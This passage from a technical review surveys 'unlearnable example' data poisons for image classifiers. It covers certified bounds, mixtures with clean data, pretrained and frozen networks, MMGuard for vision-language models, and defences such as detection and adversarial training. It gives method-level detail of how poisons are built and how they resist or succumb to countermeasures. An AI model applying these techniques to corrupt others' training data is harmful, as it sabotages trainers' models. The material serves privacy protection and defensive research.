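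The learning rate cannot be the only cause, though. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used the same network, batch size, initial learning rate and weight decay in two papers, but their results for error-minimizing noise differ by more than eight points. In the 2022 paper, they trained for 100 passes and cut the learning rate sharply halfway through, while in the 2023 paper they trained for 60 and lowered it gradually. They also generated new noise with Huang and colleagues' code in 2022 but used a published version in 2023. They did not test in either paper which of these differences mattered.

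Tests of the same attack may sometimes use different poisons. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that Fowl and colleagues released only the untargeted version of their adversarial poison, so the class-targeted version had to be made for the 2022 paper. A later test that used the released files would have measured a different poison from the one that produced the 6.25% score, which might explain the score of 29.85%.

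These differences can change which poison looks stronger. Adversarial poison did more damage than error-minimizing noise in the 2023 paper (7.96% vs. 24.56%), but slightly less in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (29.85% vs. 26.52%). Small gaps between scores from separate papers are therefore weak evidence that one poison is stronger than another.

### Can anyone prove that a poison works?

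A test score describes one trained network, and another trainer might get a better one from the same images. An owner would ideally know the highest clean accuracy that any network trained on the poison could reach, but calculating this is infeasible. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, instead bound the accuracy of networks whose weights are close to those of a surrogate:

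1. Train a surrogate on the poisoned images.
2. Add independent random noise with standard deviation σ to its weights, and measure the noisy copy's accuracy on clean images. Repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Sort the 1,000 accuracies and take one near the top as the bound.

The position in step 3 depends on how far the centre of the noisy copies may move from the surrogate. If that distance is at most η, and the bound should hold with probability q, the required quantile is:

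```
q̄  =  Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ )

with q = 0.9, η = 1 and σ = 0.8:
q̄  =  Φ( 1.28 + 1.25 )  =  0.994
```

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In this example, at most 0.6% of noisy copies around the surrogate are more accurate than the bound. Moving the centre by a distance of 1 raises that share to at most 10%, so at least 90% of the copies around the new centre have accuracy at or below the bound. Wang and colleagues also move the bound slightly higher in the sorted list to allow for using only 1,000 samples.

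At the 99% confidence level that Wang and colleagues use, the method can only cover distances up to about 1.3 times σ. With η = 2, it would need the 0.9999 quantile, which 1,000 samples are too few to estimate reliably.

Wang and colleagues also designed a poison to lower the bound. It works like class-wise error-minimizing noise, but each update lowers the average loss of several noisy copies of the surrogate. With η = 1 and σ = 0.8, the bound for this poison was 13.72% on CIFAR-10, 1.52% on CIFAR-100 and 1.61% on 100 ImageNet classes. They adjusted these figures for differences in accuracy between surrogates, so the figures are not quite raw bounds.

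### How much does the bound guarantee?

The guarantee covers randomly drawn networks, but training does not draw weights at random. If each of a ResNet-18's roughly 11 million weights receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.8, a typical noisy copy is about 0.8 × √11,000,000, or 2,650, from the original weights. A particular network at a distance of 1 from the surrogate is very unlike these copies, and its accuracy can be far above the bound.

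To test how much accuracy small weight changes could recover, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned several networks on a fifth of the clean CIFAR-10 training images and limited how far the weights could move. They also fine-tuned on the clean test images to estimate the best possible accuracy. That estimate includes memorization of the test images, so it does not predict performance on new images.

| Network before fine-tuning | Initial accuracy | After clean training images | After test images |
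|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained with weight noise, new poison | 10.68% | 12.98% | 15.31% |
| Surrogate trained without weight noise, error-minimizing noise | Below 15% | Nearly 60% | Over 85% |
| Normally trained network, new poison | 11.62% | 72.37% | 99.55% |
| Normally trained network, error-minimizing noise | 11.89% | 78.55% | 100% |

How tight the bound looks depends heavily on the surrogate as well as on the poisoned images. It looks tight for the first surrogate, whose accuracy rose only to 15.31% even after fine-tuning on the test images, but that surrogate had been trained to keep its predictions stable when its weights changed. A normally trained network on the same poison reached 72.37%, and the normally trained networks recovered most of their accuracy within a distance of 1.

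Wang and colleagues argue that the guarantee can still cover networks from ordinary training. They trained ten ResNet-18s on their poison and found that corresponding weights differed between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.01, well within the spread of the noise. Over 11 million weights, however, this amounts to a distance of about 33 between two networks, while the certified distance is 1. The guarantee also allows exceptions among networks whose weights fall within the range of the noise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the certified distance is small and that there is a gap between their bound and the best achievable accuracy.

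### A guarantee about the wrong images

In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) try to guarantee damage in a way that does not depend on the trainer's weights. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a given kind of data. It is above zero when the same image could belong to more than one class. If 70% of images that look a certain way are cats and 30% are dogs, the best classifier answers "cat" and is wrong 30% of the time.

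Since identical photographs rarely occur twice, Zhang and colleagues estimate the Bayes error from similar ones. They compare images by their ResNet-18 features and estimate how likely each class is for an image from the labels of its neighbours, giving closer neighbours more weight. They then change the pixels within the 8/255 budget to make the class less certain. They prove that, with small enough steps, this never lowers the estimated Bayes error. On CIFAR-10, the estimate rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453, and a ResNet-18 trained on the altered images reached 28.12% accuracy on clean ones.

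The proof is about error on the altered images, where an error rate of 0.2453 would still allow about 75% accuracy. That error rate therefore does not explain an accuracy of 28.12% on clean images. A poison can also work without a high Bayes error. The networks in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* classified almost every poisoned validation image correctly, so the Bayes error on those images must have been close to zero, yet the same networks classified only 10% to 15% of clean images correctly.

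## Do poisons still work when the trainer has clean data or a pretrained model?

Most of the results so far come from networks trained from random weights on datasets in which every image is poisoned. Many trainers, however, have clean images from another source or start from a network that already recognizes objects. In both cases, the network can get semantic features from sources other than the poisoned images.

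### Adding clean images

Huang and colleagues added sample-wise error-minimizing noise to a random 80% of CIFAR-10's training images and left the other 20% clean. A ResNet-18 trained on this mixture classified 86.85% of clean test images correctly, compared with 19.93% when every training image had the noise. Leaving a fifth of the images clean seems to have been enough to prevent most of the poison's effect.

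A ResNet-18 trained on the clean 20% alone reached 84.30%, so adding the 40,000 poisoned images raised accuracy by only 2.55 points, to 86.85%. Clean copies of the same images would have raised it by 10.65 points, to 94.95%. Judging a poison in a mixture therefore requires comparing a model trained on the mixture with one trained only on its clean part, because the clean part explains most of the accuracy.

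Yu and colleagues made the same comparison for other poisons, as did Fowl and colleagues. Each cell of the table shows accuracy after training on the clean part alone, followed by accuracy after training on the whole mixture. All rows except the last are for CIFAR-10.

| Poison | 90% poisoned | 80% poisoned | 50% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-wise error-minimizing noise (Huang and colleagues) | – | 84.30 → 86.85 | – | 93.75 → 94.38 |
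| Class-wise error-minimizing noise (Huang and colleagues) | – | 84.30 → 87.23 | – | 93.75 → 94.24 |
| Error-minimizing noise (Yu and colleagues) | 82.6 → 85.2 | 86.5 → 86.8 | 92.4 → 92.8 | 93.9 → 94.1 |
| Hypercube patches (Yu and colleagues) | 82.6 → 85.7 | 86.5 → 86.3 | 92.4 → 92.9 | 93.9 → 94.0 |
| Adversarial poison (Fowl and colleagues) | 82.30 → 85.34 | 87.90 → 88.23 | 92.48 → 92.20 | 93.90 → 93.65 |
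| Adversarial poison, ImageNet (Fowl and colleagues) | 45.18 → 47.81 | 53.48 → 54.24 | 62.79 → 61.20 | 64.65 → 63.95 |

Adding the poisoned images never raised accuracy by much more than three points, and sometimes lowered it. On ImageNet, a trainer with equal numbers of clean and poisoned images would have gained 1.59 points by training on only the clean ones.

Small differences in the table mean little. The three papers report 84.30%, 86.5% and 87.90% for a ResNet-18 trained on the same share of clean CIFAR-10 images, a wider spread than any gain from adding poisoned ones. Yu and colleagues also list adversarial poison, but their four mixture scores match those of Fowl and colleagues rounded to one decimal place, so they are probably the same measurements. The poison appears to add 1.7 points at the 80% level when compared with Yu and colleagues' baseline of 86.5%, but only 0.33 points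 when compared with Fowl and colleagues' original baseline of 87.90%.

Some of the gains may also come from longer training. Huang and colleagues trained every CIFAR-10 model for 60 passes over its training data, so the model trained on only the clean fifth of the data received a fifth as many weight updates as the one trained on the mixture.

The two-feature example shows why a few clean images help so much. By time 100, the shape weight was only 0.69 when every image contained the planted pattern, and 4.57 when none did. If a fifth of the images lack the pattern, the weight reaches about 3, because the loss on those images stays high until the classifier learns the shape.

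These results are poor for a saboteur. Poisoning 80% of a training set can lower accuracy by roughly eight points, mostly because the trainer loses useful images. The results are better for an owner who wants their pictures to contribute nothing, although the evidence is weakest when the poisoned share is small. With 20% of the images poisoned in Huang and colleagues' test, clean copies of those images would have added only 1.2 points. The sample-wise poisoned images added 0.63, about half as much, but a difference this small could be chance.

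### Poisoning every image of a class

The damage is much greater if the poisoner alters whole classes instead of images chosen at random. When Huang and colleagues poisoned only the bird pictures, their network misclassified almost all clean birds. Yu and colleagues poisoned several randomly chosen classes. With error-minimizing noise on three classes, a ResNet-18 recognized 1.1% of those classes' clean test images and 93.9% of the others. With five classes, the figures were 3.1% and 93.8%. Hypercube patches gave nearly the same results.

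Poisoning five of CIFAR-10's ten classes affects half of its images, so the result can be compared directly with poisoning a random half. Error-minimizing noise on a random half left overall accuracy at 92.8%. On five whole classes, it left accuracy at about 48%, the average of 3.1% on the poisoned classes and 93.8% on the clean ones. When the poisoned half is random, the network can still learn what each object looks like from the 2,500 clean images in its class. A fully poisoned class has no clean images, and the planted pattern is the easiest way to fit the label.

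The noise that Huang and colleagues transferred from ImageNet can also protect selected classes. When they added it only to CIFAR-10's airplanes, cars, ships and trucks, the trained network failed on these four classes but did no worse on the six animal classes.

A person who wants to hide from a face-recognition model is like the owner of a class, since the class consists of that person's photographs. The mixture results suggest that they would need to alter all of these photographs, because the model could learn their face from clean ones that they or their friends had already posted.

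### Fifty people among 10,575

Huang and colleagues tested this use on the 10,575 people in the WebFace collection. They set aside a fifth of each person's pictures for testing and altered the training pictures of 50 people. They then trained an Inception-ResNet, a larger convolutional network, to identify the person in each picture. Two other groups repeated the test with their own poisons.

| Poison | What the poisoner used to make it | Protected people recognized | Others recognized |
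|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing noise (Huang and colleagues) | Photographs of 100 people from another collection | 16% | 86% |
| Hypercube patches (Yu and colleagues) | Random numbers | 13.6% | Over 80% |
| Class-targeted adversarial poison (Fowl and colleagues) | A face-recognition model already trained on WebFace | 8% | – |

Fowl and colleagues' poison worked best but had the most demanding requirements, including a model trained on the collection that will later include the user's face. An ordinary user is unlikely to have such a model.

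None of the poisons reduced recognition accuracy to chance, which is about 0.01% with so many people. The network learned how faces differ by training on more than 10,000 other people, so it may have associated the protected names with some real facial features as well as with the noise.

The trainer would probably not notice. If everyone has a similar number of test pictures, a drop in accuracy from 86% to 16% for 50 people lowers overall accuracy by about a third of a percentage point.

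Face verification also continued to work well on the protected people. The planted noise had spoiled the link between their faces and their names in the network's last layer, but verification compares features from the earlier layers, which had learned to measure faces in general from everyone else's clean pictures. Anyone with one clean picture of a protected person could therefore still match it to another picture of that person.

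Verification failed only when Huang and colleagues altered everyone's pictures, so the network had no clean ones from which to learn facial features. A single user cannot do this, but a platform that controls a whole collection might be able to.

### Starting from a pretrained model

The poison in the 50 protected people's pictures had to compete with features learned from other people's clean pictures. A pretrained model already has such features before it sees any poisoned data. The trainer takes a network already trained on a large collection of images, replaces its last layer to fit the new classes, and continues training it on the new images, which is called fine-tuning.

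A pretrained network already computes features that respond to shapes and parts, so the new last layer only has to connect those features to the labels. Learning to classify images by the object may then be almost as easy as learning to classify them by the planted pattern.

In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps by fine-tuning all the layers of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. The table compares its accuracy on clean test images with that of networks trained from scratch on the same kinds of poison. The last column shows results for pretrained networks that also had clean versions of a tenth of the images. The bottom row shows BAIT, the method Li and colleagues propose to help the poisoner overcome pretraining.

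| Training images | New network | Pretrained network | Pretrained network, 10% of images clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 84.10% | – |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 10.67% | 82.72% | 82.97% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 15.18% | 74.46% | 79.81% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 16.42% | 61.82% | 77.28% |
| Hypercube patches | 13.54% | 54.20% | 74.91% |
| Game-theoretic generator | 13.25% | 23.17% | 74.50% |
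| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% | 71.88% |

Pretraining removed almost all of the transferable poison's effect but left most of the game-theoretic poison's effect. The first column is less reliable than the second, because its figure for error-minimizing noise is identical to the one Huang and colleagues published for class-wise noise and may come from a different training routine. With unaltered images, the pretrained network reached only 84.10% accuracy, about ten points less than a ResNet-18 usually reaches when trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

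The last column combines a pretrained model with clean data. Fine-tuning on the clean tenth alone gave 67.57% accuracy, and adding clean copies of the remaining images raised this to 84.10%. Adding poisoned copies instead provided 59% of that gain with error-minimizing noise, 93% with transferable unlearnable examples, and 26% even with BAIT. A pretrained network can evidently learn a lot from some poisoned images, unlike the networks trained from scratch in the earlier mixtures.

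### Do the pretrained features cause the recovery?

Li and colleagues tested their explanation by replacing the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time. Accuracy after training on the poisoned images fell as they replaced more layers. They also measured how far the weights moved during fine-tuning. With error-minimizing noise, a pretrained network's weights moved about as far as they did with clean images, and much further than a new network's did with the same noise. The pretrained network's accuracy on clean test images rose as its weights moved, so it was learning something useful.

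Pretraining also seems to help more when the pretraining images resemble the poisoned ones. CIFAR-100's photographs are much more like CIFAR-10's than SVHN's house numbers are. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with error-minimizing noise, it reached 48.58% accuracy after pretraining on CIFAR-100 but only 28.33% after pretraining on SVHN. CIFAR-100 pretraining also gave higher accuracy for the other four earlier poisons in this test. One exception was CIFAR-100 with error-minimizing noise, where pretraining on SVHN gave 62.57% and pretraining on CIFAR-10 only 33.67%.

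Pretraining does not always protect a network. The one-pixel poison made a ResNet-18 fail on clean data even though Wu and colleagues had already trained it on clean CIFAR-10 images. The two experiments differ in the poison, the pretraining data and probably the learning rate, so we cannot tell which of these determines the outcome.

### Patterns that overrule the object

Li and colleagues tried using a pretrained surrogate to generate poisons with three earlier methods. This lowered accuracy from 74.46% to 56.08% for robust error-minimizing noise but made almost no difference for the other two.

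A likely reason is that the object and the noise both point to the correct class. If the surrogate already recognizes a cat, the loss is low before the poisoner adds anything, and the noise has little left to improve. Li and colleagues' method, BAIT, makes the object and the noise disagree while the poisoner is designing the patterns. Each class has one pattern, and the method alternates between two updates:

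```
surrogate     lower  L( F(cat image + cat pattern; θ), "cat" )

patterns      lower  L( F(cat image + ship pattern; θ'), "ship" )
```

In the first update, the surrogate learns as a trainer's network would, from images that carry their own class's pattern. The second update uses weights θ', which come from a copy of the surrogate that has taken one more training step. It changes the ship pattern until the surrogate classifies a picture of a cat as a ship. A pattern that can do this is strong enough to override features the surrogate already has.

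The poisoner never releases these mismatched images. In the finished dataset, ships are labeled "ship" and carry the ship pattern, and cats are labeled "cat" and carry the cat pattern.

BAIT chooses the wrong classes in three stages. It starts with the class the surrogate is most likely to confuse with the true one, moves on to random classes, and ends with the surrogate's least likely class. With only the first stage, a fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached 23.68% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding the second stage lowered this to 20.60%, and adding the third lowered it to 14.40%.

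On CIFAR-100, BAIT lowered the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy from 55.73% to 20.77%, still far above the 1% expected from guessing. In these main tests, the poisoner's surrogate also had the same design and pretraining as the trainer's network, which real poisoners cannot count on. But the advantage does not appear to depend on this match. With a surrogate that started from random weights, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 22.83%, only about two points higher. Patterns made with the ImageNet surrogate also limited a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 to 20.58% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

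BAIT's patterns are class-wise, so one leaked original can expose the pattern for a whole class.

### Freezing the early layers

A trainer can also save computation by freezing some of the pretrained layers, which means keeping them fixed and updating only the rest. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, found that it matters which layers the trainer freezes. A ResNet-18 has four groups of layers between its first filter layer and its last layer. The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images when Wang and colleagues froze either the first two groups or the last two.

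| Training images | New network | First two groups frozen | Last two groups frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.40% | 90.54% | 93.42% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 18.47% | 64.93% | 43.15% |
| NTGA | 11.83% | 67.12% | 14.57% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 17.25% | 45.76% | 24.83% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.91% | 79.27% | 12.41% |

Freezing the early groups protected the network much better against every poison. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when they froze one group at a time. Freezing the first or second raised accuracy for several poisons, while freezing the third or fourth lowered it.

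The contrast is greatest for autoregressive noise, which a network can recognize with a small filter. The network would naturally learn this filter in its early layers, but it cannot do so when those layers are frozen. This would explain why the noise lost most of its effect.

Wang and colleagues give a more general explanation. They measured how much the noise changes a layer's output, relative to the size of its output for the clean image. This relative change grew from layer to layer in networks trained from scratch on the poison, but in pretrained networks with frozen early layers it shrank at the start and stayed small. The features of clean and poisoned images had a cosine similarity above 0.98 in the first two groups.

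They attribute this to a difference in scale. Most of the energy in a natural image is in coarse variations of brightness, while the poisons they examined have relatively more energy in fine ones. Filters that learned from natural images would then respond weakly to the noise. An extreme case is a filter that averages neighbouring pixels:

```
fine noise       +8  −8  +8  −8      averages    0   0   0
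coarse noise     +8  +8  −8  −8      averages    8   0  −8
```

The filter removes the fine noise completely but lets much of the coarse noise through.

If this is the main cause, coarse poisons such as hypercube patches or coloured blocks should survive freezing better than other poisons. Wang and colleagues did not test them. In Li and colleagues' tests without freezing, hypercube patches held up somewhat better than error-minimizing noise, but the game-theoretic poison held up better still, so coarseness is probably not the only factor.

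Wang and colleagues also tested the idea by strengthening the early layers. During pretraining, they attached small extra classifiers to these layers, which forced them to carry more information about the object. As they increased the weight of this extra training from 1 to 7, accuracy after fine-tuning on error-minimizing noise rose from 66.47% to 80.57%. This fits the explanation, but better early features could also raise accuracy after fine-tuning on unaltered images. The comparison doesn't include that baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from filtering out the noise.

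### Noise that passes the early layers

A poisoner who knows the exact pretrained weights can compute noise against them. The best such noise held accuracy to about 28% when Wang and colleagues froze the same early layers in the trainer's network. When the trainer started from different weights, accuracy rose to 45% or more. A poisoner rarely knows which pretrained model the trainer will choose, so Wang and colleagues looked for noise that depends less on particular weights.

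Their method, Shallow Semantic Camouflage, trains the surrogate to treat the noise as a pretrained network's early layers would:

```
surrogate     lower  L( F(x + δ; θ), y )  +  λ · ( difference between two Gram matrices )

noise         lower  L( F(x + δ; θ), y )
```

A Gram matrix summarizes which filters in a layer respond at the same places. If one filter gives 1, 0 and 1 at three places in an image and another gives 1, 0 and 0, the pair's entry is 1×1 + 0×0 + 1×0 = 1. The first of the two matrices is computed from the surrogate's early features for the poisoned image, and the second from a frozen reference network's early features for the clean image.

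The extra term trains the surrogate's early layers to respond to a poisoned image as they would to a clean one. The noise is optimized only to lower the classification loss, but it now has to do so through early layers that tend to suppress it. Noise that succeeds should also be more likely to pass through a trainer's frozen layers.

It only partly succeeded. The table shows results for ResNet-18s pretrained on ImageNet, with the first filter layer and the first group frozen. Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

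| Dataset | Error-minimizing noise | Best earlier poison | Shallow Semantic Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.19% | 46.88% | 32.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.27% | 40.66% | 24.39% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 57.18% | 49.35% | 31.56% |

The new noise lowered accuracy more than any of the seven earlier poisons in the comparison, to an average of 32.06% across four network designs and these three datasets. The most damaging earlier poison lowered it to 45.95%. The networks trained on the new noise still performed far above chance. With the strengthened early layers at their highest setting, one reached 55.29% on CIFAR-10.

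BAIT would be an obvious rival because it brought accuracy much closer to chance in its own tests. However, most of those tests let the trainer update every layer, which makes poisoning easier. Li and colleagues report that BAIT remained relatively effective when they froze early layers, but neither paper compares the two methods directly.

### Trainers with other labels, or none

A planted pattern also depends on the trainer using the labels that the poisoner expects. Suppose all dogs carry one pattern and all cats another. If the trainer labels the same pictures by breed, the pattern doesn't help distinguish one breed of dog from another, which pushes the network to learn features of the animal itself. According to *TextCloak* (2026), *Unlearnable Clusters* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) relaxes the requirement that the poisoner and the trainer use identical labels.

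Some trainers use contrastive learning, which needs no labels. The network sees two altered copies of the same image and learns to give them similar features, while giving different images different features. A pattern that marks a class is less of a shortcut in this kind of training, because it does not help the network distinguish one cat picture from another. He, Zha and Katabi studied poisons for contrastive learning in 2023.

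It is harder to make one poison that works against both labelled training and self-supervised training, which takes its targets from the images themselves. Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2026) write in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* that existing methods often do well against one or the other. They consider the class-wise blur the most robust across the two, but call its effect on self-supervised training underwhelming, and it has to degrade the images visibly to do more damage. They propose a method intended to poison images strongly while keeping them clearer.

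### Large models that combine images and text

Models such as CLIP learn from captioned pictures by contrastive training. *The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel* (2026) reports that an earlier method disrupted this training by combining error-minimizing noise in the picture with a trigger in the text. Larger vision-language models, which answer questions about images, may be more resilient because of their size and more extensive training, according to the paper, which also notes that research on them is limited.

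Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Learn*, study the fine-tuning of these larger models. They identify two difficulties for an owner. The model can use its existing knowledge to recognize what a protected picture shows, and it can still learn from the text if the owner alters only the picture. Their method, MMGuard, therefore adds faint noise to the picture and a short trigger to the text, and optimizes both against several surrogate models. It also steers the surrogates' attention towards the noise and the trigger, so that they learn to associate these with the desired answer.

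Zhao and colleagues tested MMGuard on nine openly available models and six datasets. They report that it consistently lowered the fine-tuned models' performance, including when the trainer mixed in other data. This is evidence that a planted shortcut can affect a large pretrained model, at least when the data owner designs the shortcut for that purpose.

Fine-tuning on a chosen dataset is still quite different from training on pictures scraped from the whole web, where a few owners' protected images would be mixed with far more clean ones. Among these experiments, the CIFAR-10 mixtures are closest to this situation. They suggest that the protected images would add little and that the model would work almost normally, but the results come from small classifiers with ten classes.

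## Can the shortcut be removed, and can a poison resist removal?

A trainer with no clean images and no pretrained model can still try to remove the planted pattern or train in a way that stops the network from relying on it. Several of these countermeasures restore most of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10. Poisoners have responded with patterns that resist some countermeasures, but another has usually worked against them.

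### Detecting a poisoned dataset

A planted pattern that is easy for a model to learn is also easy to detect, because a very simple classifier fits the poisoned images far better than ordinary ones. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* proposes a test based on this difference. The trainer fits a linear classifier or a two-layer network to the collection, and treats the collection as poisoned if training accuracy exceeds 70%.

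The paper supports the test with a theorem about class-wise random noise, in which each value of a class's pattern is +ε or −ε with equal probability. Suppose there are N images in C classes, with d colour values per image on a scale from 0 to 1. A linear classifier can then separate the complete poisoned images with a probability of at least:

```
1  −  N·C·( 2·e^(−dε²/18) + e^(−d/32) )
```

The bound approaches 1 for very large images, because the evidence for the pattern adds up over more colour values. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images, ten classes and a budget of 8/255, it is far below zero, so it guarantees nothing. It would rise above zero only at about 253,000 colour values, or images of roughly 290 by 290 pixels. Nevertheless, in the experiment, a linear classifier that used the ten noise patterns as its weights sorted 49,963 of the 50,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images correctly.

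The table shows how many training images the two simple classifiers fitted.

| Training data | CIFAR-10, linear | CIFAR-10, two layers | CIFAR-100, linear | CIFAR-100, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 46.53% | 57.33% | 31.71% | 26.52% |
| Class-wise random noise | 100.0% | 99.13% | 99.86% | 84.19% |
| Sample-wise error-minimizing noise | 99.99% | 99.77% | 99.37% | 83.94% |
| Error-maximizing noise | 82.48% | 97.52% | 37.41% | 83.34% |
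| Robust error-minimizing noise | 78.49% | 99.41% | 40.25% | 89.94% |

On CIFAR-100, the linear classifier missed the last two poisons, but the two-layer network detected all four. A three-layer network would be less useful because it also fits clean images well.

The second test works because planted patterns survive a large shift in brightness. The trainer shifts every colour value by half the full range, trains a ResNet-18 on the shifted images and checks its accuracy on held-out ones. Accuracy was below 50% on unaltered CIFAR-10 and above 90% on every poisoned version, including the one with autoregressive noise.

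A poisoner can avoid detection by altering fewer images. With 60% of the images poisoned, the second test gave accuracies of 73% to 79%, only just above the threshold. With 20% poisoned, most were below 60%. But poisoning a random 20% of the images also does little damage. False alarms are possible too, because a simple classifier can fit an easy dataset such as handwritten digits even when nobody has altered it. The trainer therefore needs a rough idea of how hard the task should be.

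### What adversarial training guarantees

Once trainers suspect a poison, they can use adversarial training, which perturbs each image to raise the loss before every weight update. Tao and colleagues prove that this limits the harm from any poison within a known budget. Their argument starts from the fact that if the poisoner moved each colour value by at most ε, the original image is within ε of the altered one. The original is then one of the images that the trainer's perturbation could produce, so:

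```
loss on the original image   ≤   highest loss within ε of the altered image
```

Adversarial training minimizes the average of the right-hand side over the data. This lowers an upper limit on the clean loss, whatever method the poisoner used.

The guarantee depends on the trainer's allowance, the largest change that adversarial training makes to any colour value. If the allowance is smaller than the poisoner's budget, these changes may not reach the original image, and the guarantee fails. If the allowance is much larger than the budget, the limit becomes loose.

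Even with a matching allowance, adversarial training gives up some accuracy, which we can calculate in Tao and colleagues' model with one robust feature and many fragile ones. With the numbers used earlier, flipping the fragile features lowered the best classifier's accuracy from 97.7% to 15.9%. Each fragile feature then averages 0.01 in the wrong direction. This is less than the trainer's allowance of 0.02, so the best adversarially trained linear classifier ignores the fragile features and is right 84.1% of the time using only the robust one. This removes the false association but also loses the useful information in the fragile features.

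Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested adversarial training on eleven poisons, using three attack steps per update and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. The last column gives results for their own countermeasure, orthogonal projection, which removes the pattern before training.

| Training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Orthogonal projection |
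|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.37% | 87.16% | 90.16% |
| Sample-wise error-minimizing noise | 24.56% | 85.64% | 65.17% |
| Class-wise error-minimizing noise | 14.49% | 85.56% | 89.98% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 26.86% | 87.07% | 25.83% |
| Adversarial poison | 7.96% | 85.32% | 14.74% |
| NTGA | 40.78% | 84.85% | 82.21% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.77% | 84.09% | 13.03% |
| Hypercube patches | 25.75% | 86.18% | 87.99% |
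| Four coloured regions | 10.32% | 85.74% | 86.87% |
| Class-wise random noise | 10.03% | 86.36% | 90.37% |
| One pixel | 15.35% | 11.77% | 87.94% |
| One pixel plus error-minimizing noise | 20.11% | 12.22% | 39.43% |

Adversarial training brought accuracy to between 84% and 87% for nine of the eleven poisons. This is seven to ten points below ordinary training on clean images, but most of the gap comes from adversarial training itself, which reached only 87.16% on clean images. It also takes roughly four times as much computation as ordinary training, because each of the three attack steps requires its own gradient.

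The allowance can be somewhat smaller than the poisoner's budget. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, a ResNet-18 trained on error-minimizing noise of size 8/255 had the following accuracies with different allowances:

| Trainer's allowance | 0 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 10.09% | 10.13% | 18.64% | 69.92% | 76.53% | 72.13% | 61.70% |

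These figures are lower than those in the previous table partly because this experiment used no random cropping or flipping. They show that the poison quickly stops working as the allowance increases, and that further increases reduce accuracy.

### Noise that lowers the adversarial loss

Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, explain why adversarial training defeats error-minimizing noise. The noise lowers the loss on the altered image, but the trainer's perturbation raises it again, so the network still has something to learn. Their robust error-minimizing noise instead lowers the loss that remains after the trainer's perturbation:

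```
minimize over θ     E [ minimum over δ of  ( maximum over δ' of  L( F(x + δ + δ'; θ), y ) ) ]
```

Here δ is the poisoner's noise, δ' is the perturbation expected from the trainer, and each has its own limit. For every update of δ, the program finds the most harmful δ' it can, holds it fixed and changes δ to lower the loss. It averages the result over several random transformations of the image, such as crops and flips. This averaging is essential. When the trainer's limit was 2/255, noise designed for that limit held accuracy to 25.41% with the averaging, but accuracy was 91.69% without it.

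The next table shows Fu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 with a poison budget of 8/255. They designed the robust noise in the last column for an allowance of 4/255.

| Trainer's allowance | Unaltered images | Error-minimizing noise | Adversarial poison | Robust error-minimizing noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.66% | 13.20% | 22.51% | 27.09% |
| 1/255 | 93.74% | 22.08% | 92.16% | 28.21% |
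| 2/255 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 90.53% | 30.69% |
| 3/255 | 90.90% | 87.71% | 89.55% | 35.80% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 88.02% | 48.16% |

An allowance of 1/255 was enough to defeat the adversarial poison, which fits the view that this poison relies on very fragile features. The robust noise still limited accuracy to 48.16% at an allowance of 4/255, though it is weaker than ordinary error-minimizing noise under standard training. Its effect also depended on the network. An adversarially trained DenseNet-121 reached 81.48% accuracy when trained on images with the robust noise, compared with 83.27% when trained on unaltered images.

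Sandoval-Segura and colleagues later got 87.07% on the same kind of noise and attributed this to changes in the training settings. One difference is the trainer's allowance, which they set to 8/255, the poisoner's full budget. Fu and colleagues' own analysis implies that the noise should fail at this setting. If the trainer can perturb an image by as much as the poisoner did, it can add −δ and restore the original. The highest loss the trainer can reach is therefore at least the loss on the original image, so the noise cannot make the image easier than it was.

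Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023) provide some support for this explanation in *Learning the Unlearnable*. With an allowance of 4/255, they got 49.17%, close to Fu and colleagues' figure. But both comparisons also involve differences in other settings, which may matter too.

A poisoner can respond by adding larger noise. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* proves that if noise of size ε can make a dataset linearly separable, noise of size ε + η can keep it separable when the trainer perturbs every image by up to η. With two classes, the trainer can lower a linear classifier's score for the correct class by at most η times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, and the poisoner can use the extra η to raise the score by the same amount. Noise of 16/255 can therefore withstand trainer perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but it is twice as large as noise of 8/255 and easier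 to see.

### Changes outside the expected budget

The guarantee does not cover the one-pixel poison, which alters a single pixel but can change its colour values by the full range of 255. Adversarial training that moves each value by at most 8 leaves a bright pixel almost as bright as before, so it reached only 11.77% accuracy. Raising the limit to 255 would not help, because the trainer's perturbation could then replace the entire picture.

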